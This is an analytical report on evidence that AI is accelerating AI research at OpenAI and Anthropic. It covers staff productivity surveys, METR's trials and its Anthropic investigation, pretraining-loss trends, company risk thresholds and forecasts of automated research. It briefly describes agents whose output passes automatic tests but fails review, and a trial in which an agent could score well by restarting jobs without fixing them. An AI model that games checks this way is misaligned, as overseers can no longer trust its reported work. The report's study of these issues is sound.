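OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer help from the company's latest internal model or from a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Infobae (2026) reports that 27 chose the internal model. Unlike an engineer, an agent is available at night and can run in several copies. The near-unanimity suggests that the preference is real, but it does not show how much faster either option would make the work, or that the model could do everything the engineer does. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce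 "AI slop" that someone must review closely before scaling it up.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has more often asked its staff to estimate their own productivity. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, a gain two to three times as large as a year earlier.

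The comparison with the year before relies on memory. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people how much of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier and had them answer by choosing a range 20 percentage points wide. It also asked for their names, which may have discouraged unflattering answers about the company's own product.

Later surveys appeared in system cards, the documents that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to the forum user wunan, the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave a median gain of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3 times. A few very large estimates raised the mean, and they had a large effect because there were fewer than 20 respondents.

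The card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a larger Slack poll with 130 respondents. Another question went to only 18 people, four of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher if the company spent three months improving its scaffold (METR, 2026). Even if those 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who agreed could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

Anthropic also cited such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but based this on other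 evidence, including its own tests.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the top of the range instead of the average.

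METR saw these polls during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic and considered them very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. It also found internal surveys from separate teams and about 15 interviews "challenging to interpret", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot do much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

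Even if the twelvefold gain were real, it would raise research effort only about 2.3-fold (12^(1/3)), assuming σ = 1 and a weight of one-third on labour.

### A survey outside the companies

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR distinguished speed, which is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, which is how much more useful a person's work is to their team because of AI. Earlier surveys had tended to mix the two.

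METR asked respondents about the value AI added to their work in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. Respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected this to reach 2.5 times in March 2027.

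Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was able to look at published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier findings on how people deceive themselves about AI, or because their work is different.

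The sample is also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. Around 70% of participants received payment, $200 on average.

METR asked a trade-off question much like OpenAI's, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of faster work, so employees have little reason to pay for it. OpenAI's question avoids that problem because it is about the team's resources instead of the respondent's own money.

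### METR's randomised trials

METR knew how unreliable such estimates could be because it had compared them with measurements. From February to June 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Each developer listed tasks they already planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks equally hard on average.

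Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. They had worked at 1/1.19, or 0.84 times, their speed without AI, but believed they had worked at 1.25 times that speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

If OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff misjudged their speedup by as much as the 16 developers did, a reported twofold gain would really be about 1.3-fold. But there is no good reason to expect the error to be the same size, because the tools have changed greatly and the 16 developers knew their own projects unusually well, which left AI less to add.

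A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
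| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain. METR still thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by then. It also thinks the trial underestimated the benefit because it did not include the developers and tasks that gained most.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

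Such omissions can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each, with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures no saving.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers never finished tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. The quality of the work also varied, because some developers wrote more tests or documentation when they could use AI. METR cut pay to a third of its earlier level, which probably drove away more people, but METR mainly blames developers' rising expectations of AI.

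Better agents therefore make this kind of trial harder to run. The more time people expect to lose by working without AI, the more they must be paid to do it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. That would stop people from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and a trial with the same number of people would detect only larger effects.

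METR's trials cover early and late 2025, before the models covered by OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest surveys existed. The trials are good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but they are too old to be a reliable measure of how much faster researchers are now.

### Why time saved overstates the gain to research

Even an accurate measure of time saved would overstate the gain if AI changed what people chose to do. METR gives the example of a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 4 of them using an agent to build an interactive dashboard for experimental data. The dashboard would have taken 120 hours by hand. The researcher spends the other 36 hours on ordinary research without AI.

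Without AI, the same week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher is 156/40 = 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent three weeks on that dashboard without AI. Suppose it is worth as much to the project as 6 hours of ordinary research. The week's work is then worth 42 hours instead of 40, or 1.05 times as much. If the researcher also spends 2 of the 36 hours checking that the dashboard shows the right numbers, the value falls back to 40 hours, while the measured speed falls only slightly, to 154/40 = 3.85 times.

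The answer also depends on which tasks the researcher has in mind. Without AI, the researcher would have spent the week on 40 hours of ordinary research, and since AI does not help with that work, the researcher is no faster at those tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, which gives the higher figure.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Some of those tasks may be very valuable, and AI can also make possible an important experiment that was previously too laborious. In such cases, time saved could understate the gain. METR's survey suggests that time saved more often overstates it, since respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value.

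Checking agents' work takes a lot of time because the work often looks better than it is. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would not accept about half of the agthe agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A researcher who counts a task as finished when the tests pass will therefore overestimate the time saved. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents also have trouble with software quality and experiment planning, so researchers need to check the experiment plans as well as the code.

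Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, bases his estimate on the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic rather than on survey answers. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. In a simple model where researchers always spend the same share of their time on coding, for example, the gain is 8 raised to the power of that share, so a share of one-third gives a gain of 2. Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution between tasks, gives less. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. His assumption about the code is doubtful if much of it goes into dashboards and other tools that nobody would have written by hand.

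### How to test troubleshooting and launching

Neither of METR's trials measured troubleshooting or launching training runs separately. The developers were fixing and extending open-source programs, and gains on that work may not carry over to work on a shared GPU cluster. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that staff used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to understand it, but did not report repairs to computing environments separately. The drop in activity on OpenAI's help channel is more relevant, but it was not measured in a controlled trial.

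A company could run a suitable trial by randomising failures instead of people. Whenever a training job crashed, a program on the cluster would randomly assign it to one of two equal groups. In the first group, an agent would have permission to diagnose the fault, repair it and resubmit the job. In the second, the job would wait for its owner as usual, and the owner could ask an agent for advice but would have to act on it personally. Every crash would be included, so researchers could not keep the failures that agents help with most out of the trial. Few would refuse to take part, since they could keep using agents for everything else.

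The trial would record staff time (including time spent checking repairs), the wait before training resumed, and the GPU-hours lost. A restart would count as a repair only if the first training steps gave the expected numbers and the fault did not return within, say, a week. Otherwise, an agent could do well by restarting jobs without fixing anything.

Failures are so common that a trial should be able to include enough of them. Suppose staff spend an average of 2 hours on each failure, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, and an agent saves half an hour. By a standard rule, a trial would need 16 × (3/0.5)² = 576 failures in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 1,152 is about 2% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded in three months.

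On a busy cluster, the two groups could affect each other. A job that an agent restarts at night may take GPUs that a job in the other group was waiting for, which would exaggerate the agent's advantage. The company could avoid this by dividing the cluster into separate sections and assigning each section to one group for a week at a time, but it would then need a longer trial.

A trial of launching would also need to assign requests at random, using runs that someone has already specified and approved. An agent would prepare and start half of them, and a person the other half. Engineers would check the settings without knowing whether an agent or a person had prepared each run, and the trial would count both the staff time saved and the GPU-hours wasted on wrong launches.

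These trials would measure time and hardware, not discoveries. Measuring research itself would be much harder. The company would have to assign whole teams to work with or without such agents for several months, give them equal computing budgets, and ask independent judges to rate the findings. If the output of similar teams normally has a standard deviation of 40%, detecting a 20% gain would take 64 teams in each group.

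## Whether AI models are improving faster than before

If AI makes researchers much more productive, AI models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers can measure this without guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and it reflects the purpose of the research more directly than the number of finished jobs does. But models can also improve faster because a company has hired more people, bought more GPUs or completed several long projects at about the same time, so it is harder to establish how much AI contributed to a speed-up than to establish that one happened.

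### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mainly to analyse data.

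The team interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also shared data on which employees had contributed to its progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

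METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can compare models released years apart, even when any single test would be too hard for the older models or too easy for the newer ones. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is the team's judgement and allows for more uncertainty than the scatter of the scores alone. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

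The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR says its main figure could be too high, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and the index favours tasks that are easy to verify. The figure could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in practice.

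The result surprised the investigators, who had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and earlier progress had depended on growing computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The result is a little more credible because it contradicts the investigators' expectations, although team members still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

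Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR warns that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Unlike the estimate of AI's share, the twofold estimate is supported by a published index.

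### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress were now twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.67, rather than 2.

METR reached its guess partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so compute could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. METR had the compute figures and is confident that this was not the cause. METR also had data on headcount, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the remaining acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in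 the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, but METR found them hard to interpret. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still small, though there are signs they will soon matter more. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed heavily to the acceleration when it began in late 2025. So AI's share must have grown over the following year, and an estimate for October 2026 would not apply to the whole period.

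One possible cause is computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more GPUs so that it can test their extra ideas. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

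If AI triples the supply of research labour and the company also triples its research compute, progress becomes three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. AI's share is therefore 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

The result depends on how much research compute Anthropic added and on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the GPUs because AI had given it more ideas to test, some of the gain from the GPUs is an indirect effect of AI. The distinction between gains from GPUs and gains from AI still matters to a government deciding whether to restrict computing power, because a limit on research compute would remove the gain from the GPUs whatever the company's reason for buying them.

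Cotra approaches the question from the other end and asks how much more productive researchers must be if AI really has doubled overall progress. Let c be the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve faster by a factor of

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

to double the total. This gives 2.5 if c is one third and 3 if c is one half, the same range that Cotra uses before widening it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments have equal weight in producing software improvements, labour must rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra then adds something for the easier discoveries that researchers have already used up, and arrives at about 10.

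Anthropic's staff reported a similar twelvefold gain, but METR largely discounted their answers, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. If labour's weight were only one third, as in some of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the required increase would be 8- to 27-fold even before the last adjustment. All these figures are far above the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value that technical workers reported to METR in the spring. Newer internal models may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, either the acceleration is smaller than METR estimates or AI accounts for less of it.

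METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. If research required labour and experiments in fixed proportions, a large increase in AI labour alone could not have doubled Anthropic's progress. METR's findings are therefore some evidence against the strictest version of the compute objection, unless research compute grew along with the labour, as Tadepalli suggests. METR is not confident in its assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

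### Why public and internal models give different pictures

The acceleration at Anthropic is harder to see in the models customers can use. Three of the newest models in METR's data were unreleased and known only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes these newer models.

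Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mythos belongs to a new family above Opus, which was previously Anthropic's largest. A company that starts selling a larger kind of model may see a one-time jump in its scores without improving any faster afterwards.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph in several ways with help from Claude Opus 5.5. The user found that a jump at Mythos fits the scores well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone. The redrawn graphs use the same few scores, so they are not new evidence, but they show that the estimate of the lasting acceleration depends on how much of the rise is assigned to the jump at Mythos.

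Release dates can distort the trend too. Suppose a company's best model improves by 15 points a year and the company always releases a model six months after training it. If the company cuts that delay to two months over a year, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12 and measures a gain of 20 points. If the company starts holding models back, the public trend slows while internal progress continues. Internal scores avoid this problem, but a company may test its internal models at stages or settings that it would never sell. Two of the unreleased versions in METR's data share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress.

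That conversion uses a recent trend of 29 points a year at Anthropic. Dividing by METR's factor of 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15. OpenAI has reported gains closer to the earlier trend, at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 14 on Epoch AI's own version. These numbers do not establish that Anthropic is now progressing nearly twice as fast as OpenAI, because each company's version may combine different tests, and a point on one may not represent the same improvement as a point on another.

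Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI capability and found it on three, beginning around the arrival of reasoning models. At about the same time, companies were using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation before answering. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress on it followed a single straight line. Progress can therefore speed up on some tasks and not on others, and a new training method can cause the speedup even if AI does none of the research.

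Revenue can mislead in a similar way as a measure of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

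### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of record, which covers only pretraining. During pretraining, a model processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how well the model predicts text kept out of its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

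In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki sets the company's results beside the abilities that appeared at each level. The middle two columns below follow from the loss:

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 makes productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
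| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model begins to solve long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | OpenAI expects further abilities at about this level but does not know which |

The differences look small, but a model needs a lot of knowledge to predict the last few difficult tokens. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The table therefore can't be used to reliably forecast the next ability.

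*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, progress should have slowed, because each further reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of computing power.

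The size of the change depends heavily on the slow period before it. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly as much as the first line falls in four years. It then barely changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same. The earlier average therefore combines a quick improvement with a long pause, and 2026 looks less exceptional compared with that quick improvement than with the average.

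In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user offers an ordinary explanation for the pause and the recovery. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its staff had already accumulated, and quickly trained larger models on computing power it had not been able to use well. gw does not insist that this happened but thinks any account involving AI should have to be more convincing than this one. OpenAI's own explanation is similar, crediting long-term research and computing power ahead of automation.

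Some of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the measurement wasn't corrected for the change, it could have hidden some progress during the pause. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a broader concern that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible but unlikely that the shape is an artefact.

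Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and argued that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Post-training can greatly improve a model without changing the base model's loss, as happened at OpenAI, where loss stayed flat for years while test scores rose. Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. A company could, for example, train on text that closely resembles the test data, which would lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else.

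Kaplan added that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. This fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute still matters because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

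In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, but its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis, published by METR researchers on December 5, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while test scores also depend on whether it can use thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach an answer. Between 2023 and 2025, improvements in reasoning could have raised the scores without changing the loss. If pretraining then improved quickly while the gains from longer reasoning slowed, the scores could have stayed on the same trend. METR presents this as a research note with less review than its usual reports.

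### The companies' thresholds for dangerous acceleration

AI companies have written rules that define a dangerous speed-up. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, crossing it requires the company to observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A company could cross this threshold while people still made every important decision.

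The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation of improvement taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. This fivefold acceleration is much larger than Anthropic's twofold threshold, so the two companies could progress at the same rate and report very different levels of risk.

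None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, and GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative level for High on research bugs. But the definition of High closely resembles OpenAI's survey question about a mid-career engineer, and 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model in response to that question. The company's test results may therefore not match its researchers' experience.

OpenAI has also proposed limits based on a model's level of ability instead of the speed of progress. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki wants companies to agree not to go below a certain loss, or past a similar limit on another measure, until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without crossing the limit.

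Anthropic's conclusions have moved closer to its threshold over the year. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

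KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The week METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

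Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimates are close to two, and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The policy also uses the word "expect", so the company need not wait until it has measured a full doubling. But METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average for a sustained period, the ratio falls below two. The index also favours verifiable tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the published evidence doesn't settle the question. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

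### What the trends say about repairs and launches

Capability scores and pretraining loss reflect every cause of progress, so they cannot isolate the effect of agents that repair computing environments and launch training runs. The earlier examples allow a rough estimate of how much of the acceleration these agents might explain. In those examples, researchers had 1.18 times as many hours for other work when agents took over all troubleshooting and job submission, and better use of GPUs allowed 1.25 times as many experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, as in Cotra's model, software progress becomes √(1.18 × 1.25), or about 1.21, times as fast. If a third of overall progress comes from growing training compute, overall progress speeds up by about 14%.

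That is about a seventh of the increase needed for a doubling. At a company that already keeps its GPUs productive 97% of the time, nearly all of the benefit would come from the saved hours, and progress would speed up by about 6%. The inputs to these estimates are illustrative, not measurements from Anthropic. The estimates suggest that if AI has caused most of a doubling, it must be doing much more than keeping jobs running, such as writing experimental code, analysing results and helping to choose what to try.

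The gain from repairs would also come only once. With software efficiency tripling every year, a 1.25-fold gain in useful GPU time equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress. After that small jump, progress would continue at the same rate as before.

Using capability indexes to measure progress also risks counting the same ability as both a cause and a result. These indexes may include tests of software work, so a model that gets better at debugging can score higher even if its debugging has not yet sped up any research. Pretraining loss avoids some of this overlap but covers only one stage of development.

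A company could use its own records to trace how agents' repairs and launches contributed to its models. For each algorithmic improvement in a released model, it could list the experiments that led to the improvement, who or what started them, how often they failed and how long they waited for repair. Anthropic already has data that attributes progress to particular employees. With the history of each experiment added, it could estimate how much later the improvement would have arrived if people had handled every launch and failure.

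## Forecasts of automated AI research and the objections to them

Forecasters extrapolate trends in AI progress to estimate when AI could fully automate AI research. Their dates depend on how they define full automation, which trend they extrapolate and whether they expect that trend to speed up. Some of the best-known forecasts have moved by several years since late 2025, first later and then earlier.

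### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do:

- **Automated coder:** the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
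- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

An AI system counts as an automated coder once it is worth more than the human engineers, even if they are still useful. OpenAI's research staff would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months, which suggests that the company had not reached even this milestone.

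The group's expectations have changed repeatedly:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence later that year |
| December 2025 | AI automates coding in the 2030s and reaches superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moves his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
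| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The December forecast is from The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and the April revision is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows cover different milestones and different people's forecasts, and the definitions have also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a superhuman AI researcher as one that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

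The latest change came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the increase to conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this speedup was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. They now put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

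By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress would require research labour to rise at least fourfold.

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
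| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | sometime in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging which ideas are promising. The full model simulates many possible histories under different assumptions. The forecasters kept those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining histories had slower growth.

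The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's investigation or other data from Anthropic. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same 80% share gives AI speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1, so the full model could have kept very different histories. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions.

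The forecast date also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 90% around the end of November 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, reaches it around February 2027. People would still supervise the work at 90%.

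The full model also depends on AI having better research taste than anyone has measured. In the median retained history, AI already matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026, which the forecasters inferred from the speed of progress. In Anthropic's test, Claude models rarely improved on researchers' choices when those choices were good. Newer models may do better. If they do not, something other than taste must explain much of the acceleration, and extrapolating the growth of taste would give the wrong date.

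The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Other forecasts and OpenAI's target

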